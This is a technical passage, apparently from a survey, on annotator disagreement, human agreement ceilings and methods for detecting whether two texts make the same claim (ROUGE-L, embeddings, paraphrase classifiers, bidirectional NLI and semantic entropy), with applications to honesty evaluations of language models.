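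Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested whether the disagreement was noise around one true answer. For each pair, they fitted one model with a single cluster of ratings and another that could use several, then compared how well the two predicted ten held-back ratings. Most pairs needed only one cluster. In 20% of pairs, however, a second cluster held more than a fifth of the weight, and the extra clusters generally improved the predictions. Adding more raters would not remove such a split. In one example, raters disagreed about whether something that a person "confesses" must be true. Attribution causes the same difficulty in claim matching.

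More context did not reduce disagreement either. The variance of the ratings was 0.34 when people compared single words, 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 when the first text was a full paragraph. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski call this result exploratory, partly because longer texts take more effort. Still, giving labellers the whole conversation may not be enough to settle disputes.

Nie and colleagues collected far more labels per item. Their dataset, ChaosNLI, has 100 labels for each of 3,113 pairs from two large inference datasets, SNLI and MNLI, and for 1,532 items from a related task. One MNLI pair reads:

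- First text: "Technological advances generally come in waves that crest and eventually subside."
- Second text: "Advances in electronics come in waves."

Of the 100 annotators, 82 chose entailment, 17 chose neutral and one chose contradiction. Xu and colleagues attribute the split to different readings of how "electronics" relates to "technological advances". Reading "generally" as allowing exceptions is another reason to choose neutral.

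For ChaosNLI, Nie and colleagues deliberately chose SNLI and MNLI pairs on which only three of the first five annotators had agreed. The new majority label differed from the original one on 25% of the SNLI pairs and 32% of the MNLI pairs, or about 4% and 5% of the full development sets. Agreement figures from ChaosNLI would therefore understate agreement on a random sample.

### Mistakes and real differences

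Annotators can also disagree because some of their labels are mistakes. In *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), four annotators labelled 500 MNLI pairs from ChaosNLI and wrote a one-sentence reason for each label. At least a month later, the same four judged all 1,933 combinations of label and reason, including their own, without being told who had written them. A label counted as an error if everyone who had given it rejected their own reason for it.

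In one pair, the first text puts the price of a newspaper insert at perhaps "as low as 5 or 6 cents", and the second gives a price of up to $5. After four annotators reviewed the labels, only neutral remained. One annotator had chosen entailment, but all four later rejected it. Another had chosen contradiction and later rejected it, though two colleagues found it reasonable.

By this test, 37.6% of the pairs had at least one wrong label. Weber-Genzel and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as Cohen's kappa does but can handle more than two annotators. Alpha rose from 0.35 to 0.50 when they removed labels that their own annotators had rejected, and to 0.69 when they instead kept only labels that most of the other annotators accepted. The increase to 0.69 is partly automatic, since discarding unpopular labels makes the remaining ones more alike.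 After they removed the self-rejected labels, pairs still had 1.5 different labels on average, so much of the variation was real.

The method takes a lot of time. Each annotator spent about 26 hours on the first round, or three minutes per pair, and another 15 hours on the second. A faster version for claim matching would ask annotators for reasons only on pairs whose first three labels differ.

Annotators' reasons also show what kind of disagreement they have. Jayaweera and Dorr (2025), in *From Disagreement to Understanding*, distinguish ambiguous text, gaps in the guidelines, and the behaviour of annotators. In one of their examples, an organisation hopes to add 25 or 35 people once its new building is open. That may or may not suggest a waiting list, and no instruction changes what the sentence means. But a guideline can settle whether to treat two texts as referring to the same person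 or time. Some annotators also mistake similar wording for similar meaning, as a crude detector does.

Two annotators may agree about the text and still choose different labels. In *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025) sorted the reasons in VariErr into eight categories. They found cases where both annotators noted that the first text did not mention something, but one chose neutral and the other contradiction. Personal habits also affect the labels. The share of neutral labels ranged from 44% for one annotator to nearly 60% for another.

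Negation seems to explain little of the disagreement between labellers. In *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?*, Choi (2026) tagged ChaosNLI pairs for negation, words like "every" and "most", and related features. Together, these features accounted for only a few percent of the variation between items. Negated pairs are still worth including when testing detectors, but evaluators will have to collect labels to find the pairs people disagree on.

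### The human agreement ceiling

When people disagree about a pair, no detector can agree with all of them. The *human agreement ceiling* is the highest score a detector can get given this disagreement. This ceiling depends on how the evaluator scores the detector.

If a system is scored on agreement with one randomly chosen annotator, its best strategy is to give the most common label for each pair. Its highest expected score on a pair is therefore the share of annotators who chose that label, which is 82% for the electronics pair. Two randomly chosen annotators agree less often, because either may have chosen a less common label. Their expected agreement is the sum of the squared shares, 0.82² + 0.17² + 0.01², or about 70%.

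The table does the same for four ChaosNLI pairs. The last column merges neutral and contradiction into "different", as a one-way entailment rule would.

| First text / second text | Entailment, neutral, contradiction | Best agreement with one person | Two random people | Best with two labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A woman sits wearing headphones / she is listening to music | 7, 93, 0 | 93% | 87% | 93% |
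| Technological advances come in waves / so do advances in electronics | 82, 17, 1 | 82% | 70% | 82% |
| Las Vegas was the place for adult fun / it was billed as fun for all ages | 6, 33, 61 | 61% | 48% | 94% |
| Tourist offices can be very helpful / some are very unhelpful | 25, 49, 26 | 49% | 37% | 75% |
| Average | | 71% | 61% | 86% |

A judge that always gave the most common label would agree with a random person 71% of the time on these pairs, while people would agree with each other only 61% of the time. Against the majority label, the judge would score 100% and a random person 71%. A judge can outscore individual people this way without understanding the sentences better than they do, because the majority label averages out the slips and habits that make each person depart from it now and then. "Better than a human annotator" often means only that a judge matches the majority label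 more often than one person does.

The majority label varies slightly from one group of labellers to another. Nie and colleagues had a second group of 100 people label 200 of the pairs from each source. The two groups' majorities matched on 94% of the SNLI pairs and 86% of the MNLI pairs. A judge that scores well above 86% on such MNLI pairs may be fitting chance features of one group's labels.

The ceiling set by annotator agreement limits what an evaluator can show with a given set of labels. A judge can be more accurate than that ceiling implies, because it loses points for correct answers wherever most annotators made the same mistake. A judge that reaches the ceiling can also still be wrong.

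The ceiling also depends on the labelling rule. Merging the neutral and contradictory labels, which someone counting recurrences does not need to tell apart, raised the average in the table from 71% to 86%. A more precise rule can also raise agreement. If the rule said that a general claim asserts every case it plainly includes, some of the 17 people who chose neutral on the electronics pair would presumably switch.

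Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, tested the effect of clearer rules on a political science task. They labelled 100 texts, wrote a codebook with better definitions and explicit rules for mixed cases, then labelled the same texts again. Their agreement, measured by alpha, rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Having seen the texts before may have helped them, but most recent language models, which had no memory of the first round, also agreed with them more under the new codebook. Two small older models did worse with the longer instructions.

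High agreement can also come from a bad rule, such as one that accepts only identical wording.

### Testing whether a judge can replace an annotator

An evaluator with a few hundred human labels may want an LLM judge to label the remaining thousands of items. Raw accuracy is a poor basis for deciding whether to use one, because 80% may be close to the best achievable score on one task and far below it on another. The *alternative annotator test*, which Calderon and colleagues introduced in 2025, leaves out one human annotator at a time and checks whether the judge agrees with the remaining annotators about as well as that person did, within a fixed margin. The test requires the same people to label every item, which often does not happen.

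Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, remove that requirement. Their test works as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of items from the labelled set, with replacement, as large as the set itself.
2. For each sampled item, draw three human labels, and calculate alpha for these all-human panels.
3. Replace one of the three labels with the judge's verdict and calculate alpha again.
4. Subtract the first alpha from the second and add a margin, which is 10% of the human disagreement (one minus the human alpha).
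5. Repeat many times. The judge passes if the fifth percentile of the results is above zero.

If people reach an alpha of 0.60, the margin is 0.04, so the alpha of the panel that includes the judge has to stay reliably above about 0.56. On ChaosNLI, three people reached an alpha of only 0.28. Replacing one of them with Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.6 Terra raised it to 0.31, while replacing one with the small Llama 3.2 3B lowered it to 0.23.

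Omar and colleagues ran 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations with one standard prompt, and in 95 with the best prompt for each. Results depended heavily on the dataset, with every model passing on one and none passing on four others. Passing on another task is therefore weak evidence that a model can match claims.

Omar and colleagues checked the test on a set of images with known answers. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. In simulations with 100 items, the test passed 88% of judges that were better than the human annotators and fewer than 5% of those that were worse. Tasks with only two possible labels need more items, so 200 pairs would be a safer target when the labels are "same" and "different".

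When people barely agree, the margin becomes so wide that a judge answering at random can pass. In the simulations, this happened when alpha was below 0.1, and Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. An evaluator should also run the test separately on the hard pairs, because a judge that fails on every negation could still pass on a random sample with few negations.

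### When models and people disagree about the same texts

Nakamura and colleagues argue that a model often disagrees with a human label because the text or labelling rule is unclear, not because the model made a mistake. They compared 13 language models with three human coders on 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. In the seven studies with the highest human agreement, the models matched one coder's label on 89% of texts when the other two coders agreed, but on only 66% when they did not. The models also disagreed with one another much more on texts the human coders disagreed on.

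This is good evidence that people and models find the same texts difficult, but it explains only part of the total disagreement, because texts that divide people are a minority. In those seven studies, two coders gave the same label about 87% of the time. Based on the combined averages, roughly two thirds of the disagreements between models and the third coder fell on texts where the other two coders had agreed.

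Human coders also depart from the majority. The published agreement figures imply that a coder differed from two agreeing colleagues on about 8% of texts in these studies, compared with 11% for the models. In the seven studies with lower agreement, both figures were about 19%. So the models were only slightly less reliable than a person on clear texts, and their average includes some small, older models. However, the coders were untrained, and trained coders might have disagreed less often.

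Disagreement among labellers also doesn't prove that both answers are defensible. In VariErr, labellers later rejected many of their own minority labels as errors. If similar wording misleads both the judge and some labellers, their shared mistake will look like ambiguity.

The direction of a judge's verdicts affects the recurrence rate even when the pairs really are ambiguous. Suppose people split evenly on 20% of pairs, and a judge calls all of those pairs "same". It would agree with a randomly chosen person half the time on these pairs, as another person would, so they would be unlikely to make it fail a replacement test. But the measured recurrence rate would be ten percentage points higher than the average human labeller's.

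Evaluators can guard against this by separating the pairs on which all the labellers agree from the rest. If the judge gives a different verdict on one of those pairs, evaluators can count it as an error unless rechecking the pair shows otherwise. For the remaining pairs, they can compare how often the judge and the labellers label pairs "same". This shows whether the judge is more lenient or stricter than the labellers, even when the correct verdict is unclear.

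## Comparing by shared words, embeddings and paraphrase classifiers

Word-overlap scores, embeddings and small paraphrase classifiers can compare millions of pairs with little compute. Word-overlap scores and embeddings need a cutoff but no training on labelled examples. An evaluator can use a set of labelled pairs to check whether any of these detectors is good enough.

### Shared words

Chin-Yew Lin proposed the ROUGE family of scores in 2004 for grading short summaries. ROUGE-L, the member that evaluators most often use to compare answers, rewards an output for containing the target's words in the same order. In the version that *Out of the BLEU* (2022) sets out, the calculation has four steps:

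1. Split both texts into words, ignoring capitals and punctuation.
2. Find the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order. Other words may come in between.
3. Divide the length of the LCS by the number of words in the output to get *P*, and by the number of words in the target to get *R*.
4. Calculate the score as 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*), which equals twice the LCS divided by the total number of words in both texts.

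The bridge target and candidate A, "Corrosion forced the Arden Bridge to shut in 2019," each have nine words. Their LCS is "the Arden Bridge in 2019", which has five words. "Corrosion" appears in both but doesn't count, because it comes first in A and last in the target. The score is 10/18, or 0.56. The table gives the scores for all six candidates and their verdicts under the honesty rule.

| Candidate | Words | LCS | ROUGE-L | Correct verdict |
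|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (reworded) | 9 | 5 | 0.56 | same |
| B (no cause) | 6 | 6 | 0.80 | different |
| C (2018) | 9 | 8 | 0.89 | different |
| D (denial) | 11 | 8 | 0.80 | different |
| E ("some engineers say") | 10 | 5 | 0.53 | different |
| F ("Rust") | 1 | 0 | 0.00 | same |

No cutoff separates the true matches from the false ones, because any cutoff low enough to accept A also accepts B, C and D. A cutoff of 0.6 accepts those three and rejects both true matches. Some evaluators first apply stemming, which reduces words to a common base so that "close" matches "closed". Stemming raises the denial's score to 0.90, the highest of the six, and leaves A at 0.56.

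The score is also too low for long answers. A 100-word answer that contains the target word for word scores only 18/109, or 0.17. Using *R* alone fixes this, since *R* is then 1, but a long answer can also match words like "the", "in" and "of" by chance.

ROUGE-L is still a good way to find copying. A high score between a model's output and a long passage from its training data is strong evidence that the model reproduced the passage nearly word for word, and repeating the calculation with the same settings gives the same score. ROUGE-L is also useful for checking a test set. If it alone separates the "same" pairs from the "different" ones, the set has too few hard pairs to show whether a better detector detects anything beyond similar wording.

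### Embeddings and cosine similarity

During training, an embedding model learns to give related texts similar vectors, or lists of numbers, so it can connect "shut" with "closed" and "rust" with "corrosion". The usual measure of closeness is *cosine similarity*, which depends on the angle between two vectors:

cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|)

Cosine similarity multiplies the numbers in matching positions of two vectors, adds the products, and divides the sum by the product of the vectors' lengths. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the result is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. Vectors that point the same way score 1, and vectors at right angles score 0.

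Embeddings can also match claims across languages, where shared words are nearly useless. The German version of the bridge claim shares only "Arden" and "2019" with the English target. *Examining Multilingual Embedding Models Cross-Lingually Through LLM-Generated Adversarial Examples* (2025) tested whether models placed a French or German sentence closer to its true translation than to four misleading alternatives. The models got between about 90% and 95% of these right, compared with 20% for guessing. But picking the closest of five sentences is easier than deciding whether any of them makes the same claim, because one is always correct.

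The main weakness of embeddings is that they can rate two texts as similar even when the texts disagree. A statement and its denial have the same topic, occur in the same kinds of documents and match the same searches. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example with a long sentence about grants for Fulbright scholars. Changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" gave a cosine similarity of 0.96 between the two versions. Negating one of the sentences raised the similarity to 0.98.

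Hedges cause similar problems. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) compares "Global warming is real" with sentences on the same topic that express different degrees of certainty, and reports that ordinary embedding models are insensitive to negation. It tries to fix this by training the models further on contrasting sentences written by an LLM.

Embeddings do register negation, at least to some extent. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) examines AI agent systems that use a cosine cutoff to decide whether a new decision agrees with an earlier one. People usually reverse a decision by adding or changing a word or two, but restate it in new words. The paper measured this with Jaccard overlap, the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Reversals had an average overlap of about 0.72 with the original, compared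 with 0.06 for faithful restatements.

In all 180 cases in that natural comparison, the reversal moved the embedding less than the restatement did. When the paper controlled for word overlap, the reversal moved it more in 29 of 36 comparisons. Embeddings therefore respond to reversed meaning, but the change in wording usually has a larger effect. This explains the failure, but it doesn't make a cutoff any safer, because real outputs have the same imbalance. Candidate A has a Jaccard overlap of 0.50 with the target, so it is much easier to match than most of the restatements in that study.

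Style also affects the score. Nam, Langlois and colleagues (2026), in *IDEAlign*, rewrote two teachers' comments about students' mathematical reasoning in a more formal style, without changing the content. Similarity between the two rose by 17% to 82%, depending on the embedding model. This is only one pair, chosen because its similarity was unusually low, so the increase may be larger than usual. But a model's press statement and its one-line answer differ in style at least as much as these comments did, so style could affect their score too.

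The main experiment in *IDEAlign* is less informative about embeddings than it seems. Experts saw three comments at a time and picked the one whose ideas differed most. All 16 embedding models did about as badly as uniform guessing on the mathematics comments. However, Nam and colleagues converted the similarity scores for the three pairs to probabilities by dividing each score by the sum of all three. Scores of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.70 become 38%, 33% and 29%, which is close to uniform even though the scores clearly single out one comment. Counting how often each model ranked the experts' choice first would have been a fairer test.

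### Choosing a cutoff

The evaluator has to pick a similarity score above which two sentences count as the same claim. The usual method is to score a set of labelled pairs, try every cutoff, keep the best one, and then measure its accuracy on other labelled pairs. Each embedding model needs its own cutoff, because one model may give unrelated sentences a score of 0.2 and another may give them 0.7.

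"Best" often means the highest F1. That can be a poor choice for a recurrence rate, because F1 depends on the base rate and gives no credit for true non-matches. Suppose that half the labelled pairs match, and the evaluator is considering two cutoffs:

| | Loose cutoff | Strict cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 65% |
| Share of non-matches accepted | 30% | 5% |
| F1 when half the pairs match | 0.82 | 0.76 |
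| Measured rate when 5% of pairs match | 33% | 8% |

The loose cutoff has the higher F1, but using it would give a recurrence rate more than six times the true one. The evaluator should therefore choose the cutoff on a random sample of the outputs, or at least reweight the labelled pairs to match the expected base rate.

### Test pairs built from knowledge graphs

Most test sets need human labels, but *Semantic-KG* (Wei, Morrell and colleagues, 2025) creates pairs whose labels are known in advance. It starts from four knowledge graphs, databases that store facts as two things joined by a relation, such as "benidipine – increases effect – bradycardia". The graphs cover general knowledge, biomedicine, finance and biology.

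The method samples a small group of connected facts and has GPT-4o describe them twice, which gives a matching pair. To make a non-matching pair, it changes the facts before GPT-4o describes them, by removing a thing or a relation or replacing one with another. For example, "increases effect" may become "decreases effect". GPT-4o then extracts the facts from each text, and the method keeps a text only if the extracted facts exactly match the facts it was written from.

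A human check of 100 texts found 99 correct, although two annotators agreed that only 75 sounded natural. The automatic check may miss relations written backwards. One worked example in the prompt gives the fact that Count Brandenburg was a child of Frederick William II of Prussia, but describes the king as the count's child. If GPT-4o learns to write the relation backwards, it may also read it backwards and recover the original fact.

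Wei and colleagues set each method's cutoff to maximize F1 on separate data, while the LLM judges answered "yes" or "no". The table averages the published F1 scores over the four subjects. The embedding model is OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large.

| Method | Relation removed | Relation replaced | Thing removed | Thing replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Embeddings | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
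| GPT-4o | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| Always "same" | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The column for replaced relations comes closest to testing whether a method can tell a claim from its denial. ROUGE-L scores lower there than a detector that accepts every pair, and embeddings score only slightly higher than that detector. In finance, where the replacements swap "raise" with "decrease" and a positive impact with a negative one, ROUGE-L scored 0.22. Half the pairs match, so a score that low means ROUGE-L missed at least three quarters of the true matches, probably because its cutoff was too high for the test data.

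The results for removed things seem to favour the simpler methods over GPT-4o, but they are weak evidence. Removing things also deleted about 60% of the relations on average, so one text often contained much less information than the other, and a method could detect the change from length alone. The judges' prompt also included an instruction to reject pairs that describe different concepts or relationships, but did not mention missing information. A judge that accepted a shorter version of the same facts may simply have applied a different matching rule from the one used to label the pairs.

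The texts average roughly 90 to 200 words, and the number of changes between a non-matching pair can be up to 70% of the number of things in the text. Many of these pairs are therefore easier to tell apart than C and the target, which differ by one digit. The LLMs are also old by now. The more lasting result is that a method's score depends heavily on the kind of change, so its overall score is a poor guide to whether it will catch denials.

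### Paraphrase classifiers and their training data

What a paraphrase classifier accepts depends on the labelled pairs in its training data, and three collections have been especially influential.

The oldest dataset is MRPC, where true matches are common because a classifier first selected likely paraphrases. Of the 1,730 test pairs, 67% are paraphrases, so a detector that always answers "same" gets 67% accuracy and an F1 of 0.80. Any published score on MRPC should be compared with those figures. A classifier trained on MRPC also learns a match rate far higher than that of most safety evaluations.

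Quora Question Pairs contains questions from the site Quora, with labels that mark duplicates. Researchers still use it to teach models to tell duplicates from non-duplicates. *Enhancing Paraphrase Type Generation* (2025) first trains a classifier on these pairs, then trains it further to recognize particular kinds of rewording. But questions don't assert anything, and two questions are duplicates if one answer serves both. "Did the Arden Bridge close in 2019?" could reasonably count as a duplicate of "Did the Arden Bridge stay open after 2019?", even though the corresponding statements contradict each other. This standard is close to the same-fact-check rule, which is unsuitable for counting lies.

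Paraphrase classifiers may work better if their training data labels the kind of rewording in each pair. Wahle reports that models trained this way are better at finding duplicate Quora questions than models trained only on "paraphrase" and "not a paraphrase". For claim matching, the labels would also let an evaluator accept a change of word order and reject a change of tense without training a new classifier.

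*PAWS* was a response to classifiers that relied on shared words. It creates sentence pairs by rearranging words and by back-translation, which translates a sentence into another language and back. In one pair labelled as not a paraphrase, the first sentence has "568 wz.1902 guns in the Polish inventory" and the second has 568 Polish guns "in the inventory of wz. 1902". A classifier cannot tell such pairs from paraphrases by counting shared words, so it has to learn something about word order.

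*PAWS* has few pairs that use different words for the same claim. A full test of a detector needs matching and non-matching pairs, each with both high and low word overlap. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* notes that no adversarial paraphrase set contains matching pairs with low overlap. A recurrence count is most likely to miss these rewordings.

### Testing classifiers outside their own data

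Michail and colleagues created the PARAPHRASUS benchmark after finding that Llama 3 did little better than chance on PAWS-X, a translated version of part of *PAWS*, while much smaller classifiers trained on *PAWS* did well. When they tried both on ordinary sentence pairs, the trained classifiers labelled many clearly different sentences as paraphrases, and Llama's answers looked more sensible.

They then assembled ten datasets with 43,976 pairs in total, and divided them into three kinds of test:

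- *Mixed pairs.* PAWS-X, MRPC and a new set of 338 hard pairs contain both paraphrases and non-paraphrases. The error rate is the share of wrong verdicts.
- *No paraphrases.* Three sets come from NLI data, using only pairs labelled neutral or contradiction. Two come from similarity data, using only pairs with low ratings. Every "same" verdict is a false match.
- *Only paraphrases.* One set has 167 pairs from guidelines for a notation that gives sentences with the same meaning the same structure. The other has 600 pairs of sentences rewritten for different reading levels. Every "different" verdict is a missed match.

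The 338 hard pairs come from a dataset of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity from 0 to 5, and all have ratings between 4 and 5. A semantics expert and a student labelled them separately and disagreed on 56 (kappa 0.63). They settled most of these by discussion and marked the remaining 13 as non-paraphrases. Only 109 of the 338 were labelled paraphrases in the end, so even sentences that people rate as nearly identical usually differ in some detail.

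Michail and colleagues tested Llama 3 with several prompts and XLM-R, a small multilingual model that they trained on *PAWS*. Published results on the benchmark appear to cover only these two small models. The table gives error rates in percent. The second-to-last column averages the sets with no paraphrases, and the last column averages the sets with only paraphrases. The bottom row gives the error rates for a detector that always answers "different".

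| Detector | PAWS-X | MRPC | 338 hard pairs | False matches | Missed matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R trained on *PAWS* | 15.2 | 33.4 | 54.1 | 30.0 | 18.3 |
| Llama 3, "paraphrases" | 44.7 | 23.6 | 56.2 | 9.3 | 11.8 |
| Llama 3, "semantically equivalent" | 40.7 | 45.9 | 37.6 | 1.2 | 41.0 |
| Llama 3, "expressing the same content" | 38.1 | 37.5 | 41.7 | 1.6 | 36.4 |
| Llama 3, "paraphrases", with four *PAWS* examples | 39.0 | 33.2 | 44.7 | 2.1 | 31.6 |
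| Always "different" | 44.0 | 67.0 | 32.2 | 0 | 100 |

XLM-R had an error rate of about 15% on PAWS-X, but this good result did not carry over to other data. On MRPC, it made about as many errors as a detector that labels every pair "same", and it also labelled "same" 47% of the sentence pairs that people had rated 3 or lower for similarity.

Michail and colleagues tried to find out why, but the cause is still unclear. They replaced some of the difficult non-matches in the training data with random sentences, since XLM-R had seen hardly any obviously unrelated sentences. Replacing a quarter of them reduced false matches from 30% to 27%, but replacing three quarters raised them to 69%, presumably because the model learned to accept any two related sentences. Training on labels from Llama 3 also made the results worse.

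On the 338 hard pairs, always answering "different" is right 68% of the time, and every detector in the table does worse. This is partly because that baseline is high and because even two careful people disagreed on 17% of the pairs. Still, none of these detectors would be safe to use on statements that nearly match the target.

Suppose 10% of a model's outputs repeat the target and Llama's average error rates in the table apply. Asking whether the sentences are "paraphrases" would give a recurrence rate of about 17%, while asking whether they are "semantically equivalent" would give about 7%. Some of the strict prompt's missed matches may be defensible, because simplified sentences can lose details. But it also rejected 35% of the much cleaner pairs from the notation guidelines.

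Llama made some surprisingly basic errors. With all three descriptions, it rejected "The girl was saddened by the disaster" as a match for "The disaster saddened the girl". It also accepted a pair in which one sentence says that a threat did not come from sleeper cells and the other says that they were the only significant threat. In an honesty evaluation, that mistake would mean counting a denial as a repeat. When at least one prompt gave a wrong verdict, another gave the right one 92% of the time, so having a person review pairs with conflicting verdicts would catch most of the errors.

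An evaluator can turn the model's verdict into a score instead of adjusting the prompt. In *Paraphrase Generation Evaluation Powered by an LLM*, Lemesle, Chevelu and colleagues (2025) base their score on a log-likelihood ratio, which compares the probabilities the LLM assigns to two alternatives. The ratio has a natural cutoff at zero, where both are equally likely. They report that the score depends much less on shared words than the usual measures do. An evaluator with labelled pairs could also move the cutoff to make the detector stricter, and count how many more true matches it then misses.

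## Comparing by entailment in both directions

Word-overlap scores and cosine similarity are the same whichever statement comes first, so they cannot show that candidate B follows from the target but leaves out the cause. An NLI model can show this because it treats the two texts differently. It takes them together, with the *premise* first and the *hypothesis* second, and outputs a probability for each of three labels: entailment, neutral and contradiction. It is trained to predict which label people would choose, not directly to detect whether two statements make the same claim.

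To check whether two texts make the same claim, an evaluator runs the model on the pair, then swaps the texts and runs it again. If the label is entailment both times, the evaluator counts them as the same claim. The table shows the labels a careful reader would give for three of the bridge candidates.

| Candidate | Candidate entails target? | Target entails candidate? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
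| A (reworded) | yes | yes | same |
| B (no cause) | no | yes | different |
| F ("Rust") alone | no | no | different |
| F with its question | yes | yes, if corrosion means rust | same |

An evaluator can add F's question before each text, but an NLI model may still label one direction neutral, since metals other than iron corrode without rusting. A standard NLI model has no input for instructions such as the honesty rule's allowance for "rust", so the evaluator has to edit the texts beforehand or correct the results afterwards.

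### Combining the two results

Requiring the entailment label in both directions is the strictest common way to combine the results. Some evaluators average the two entailment probabilities instead, which can produce a false match. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.98 that the target entails B and 0.10 that B entails the target. The average is 0.54, so B passes a cutoff of 0.5 even though one direction clearly fails. Using the lower probability avoids this.

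*Functional Entropy* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) also tests a much looser score, the average probability that the texts do not contradict each other. B would score close to 1 because leaving out a cause doesn't contradict anything. This score is better for finding conflicting answers than for counting repeated claims.

If C and the target cannot both be true, they contradict each other in either order. But an NLI model classifies each order separately, so its two labels can disagree. If it labels a pair contradiction in one order and neutral or entailment in the other, at least one label is probably wrong, and the pair is a good candidate for human review.

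### Grouping answers by meaning

The best-known use of mutual entailment is *semantic entropy*, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023 and Farquhar and colleagues developed further in 2024. It estimates how uncertain a language model is by asking it the same question several times and measuring how widely the meanings of its answers vary. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the method, which works as follows:

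1. Sample several answers to one question, typically ten.
2. Put the first answer in a group of its own.
3. Compare the next answer with a representative of each existing group, usually the group's first member, in both directions.
4. Add the answer to the first group where both directions give entailment. If there is none, start a new group.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until every answer has a group.
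6. Calculate the entropy, *H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ, where *p*ᵢ is the share of answers in group *i*.

When the language model's probabilities for its answers are available, the original version uses them instead of these shares. The 2023 work used an NLI model for step 3. The 2024 work used GPT-3.5 to check whether one possible answer "semantically" entails another, so the algorithm can also use an LLM in place of the NLI model.

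If all ten answers have the same meaning, the entropy is 0. If all ten meanings differ, it is 2.30, using natural logarithms. Groups of seven, two and one give 0.80. If the detector wrongly splits the group of seven into four and three, the entropy rises to 1.28, and the model looks less consistent than it is.

Researchers usually assess such scores by how well they identify wrong answers. They report the *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. The AUROC is only indirect evidence about matching, because a model can repeat the same wrong answer ten times and get a low uncertainty score even when the matching is correct.

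### When the groups depend on the order

Sameness of meaning is transitive, so if X means the same as Y, and Y the same as Z, then X means the same as Z. A detector's verdicts may not be transitive, because the detector makes mistakes or applies a looser rule. *Anchor and Check* (Chejarla, 2026) gives an example using dates. A rule that ignores missing detail matches "2000" with both 1 January 2000 and 2 February 2000, although those two dates conflict.

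The same thing can happen with three answers about the Arden Bridge: "In 2019", "In March 2019" and "In June 2019". Suppose a detector matches "In 2019" with each of the other two answers but doesn't match those two with each other. The groups then depend on how the algorithm uses these results.

| Order of answers | Comparing with each group's first answer | Joining every chain of matches |
|---|---|---|
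| 2019, March, June | all three together | all three together |
| March, 2019, June | March with 2019; June alone | all three together |
| June, 2019, March | June with 2019; March alone | all three together |

*VISTA* joins every chain of matches, which is called taking *connected components*. This removes the effect of order, but it always puts March and June in the same group. Comparing each new answer with one representative of a group separates them only in some orders. The same three answers and verdicts can therefore give an entropy of 0, with one group, or 0.64, with two. An algorithm could always keep March and June apart by requiring a new answer to match every member of a group, but "In 2019" would still join whichever of them came first. Strict mutual entailment, applied without errors, would give three groups, because "In 2019" does not entail either month.

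In practice, the order in which samples are compared may have only a modest effect. Bouchard and colleagues used an LLM to decide which sampled computer programs were equivalent, and shuffled the order of the programs ten times. The AUROC typically varied by two to four percentage points between runs. This result may not carry over to statements that differ in detail, because a vague statement can match several specific ones.

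An evaluator with a target claim can avoid the problem by comparing every output directly with the target. Chejarla uses a model's main answer as the target and checks each additional answer only against that answer.

### Shortcuts from the training data

Early NLI models often got the right label by using shortcuts, such as treating shared words as evidence of entailment. HANS, a test set that McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen published in 2019, exposed this shortcut with pairs much like the rearranged ones in *PAWS*, such as "The mayor warned the engineer" and "The engineer warned the mayor". Testing entailment in both directions does not prevent this error, because the word overlap is equally high both ways.

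Another shortcut was to guess the label from the hypothesis alone, since people had written many of the training sentences to fit a given label and their habits left clues. If writers often use "not" when asked for a contradiction, a model can learn to answer "contradiction" whenever the hypothesis contains "not", regardless of the premise. *Math Natural Language Inference* (de Paiva, Gao and colleagues, 2025) found that recent LLMs are less prone to this on the paper's mathematical sentences than earlier systems were.

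The same work found that LLMs were worst at labelling neutral pairs, a weakness that matters more for matching claims. Three team members with mathematical training each wrote an entailed, a contradictory and a neutral sentence for each of 31 sentences from mathematics abstracts, which made 279 pairs. Ten LLMs labelled between 71% and 91% of all pairs correctly, but between 48% and 85% of the neutral ones.

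A neutral label keeps B from matching the target. In one example, the premise was that *magnetic* monopoles form an abelian group, and the hypothesis was that monopoles do. Dropping "magnetic" makes the claim broader, so it no longer follows, but none of the first five models matched the human label. Of the pairs that GPT-4 itself wrote to be neutral, it later labelled 41% as entailment.

All ten models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones probably do better. It is still worth testing any detector on the easiest case, a statement paired with itself, where the correct answer is always entailment. De Paiva and colleagues checked 2,312 such pairs and found three errors.

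### Short answers and long ones

A model may answer the same question with a name, a sentence or a paragraph. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (Hoche, Guimard and Franchi, 2026) tested how detectors handle this variation, using answers that Llama 3.1 8B gave to factual questions. The table shows mean similarity scores from three of their tests, each with 1,000 pairs. The last column is for an embedding model they trained as a replacement, and a dash marks a combination without a published score.

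| Pair | Same answer? | NLI model | Ordinary embeddings | Trained replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest and longest correct answers | yes | 0.29 | – | 0.80 |
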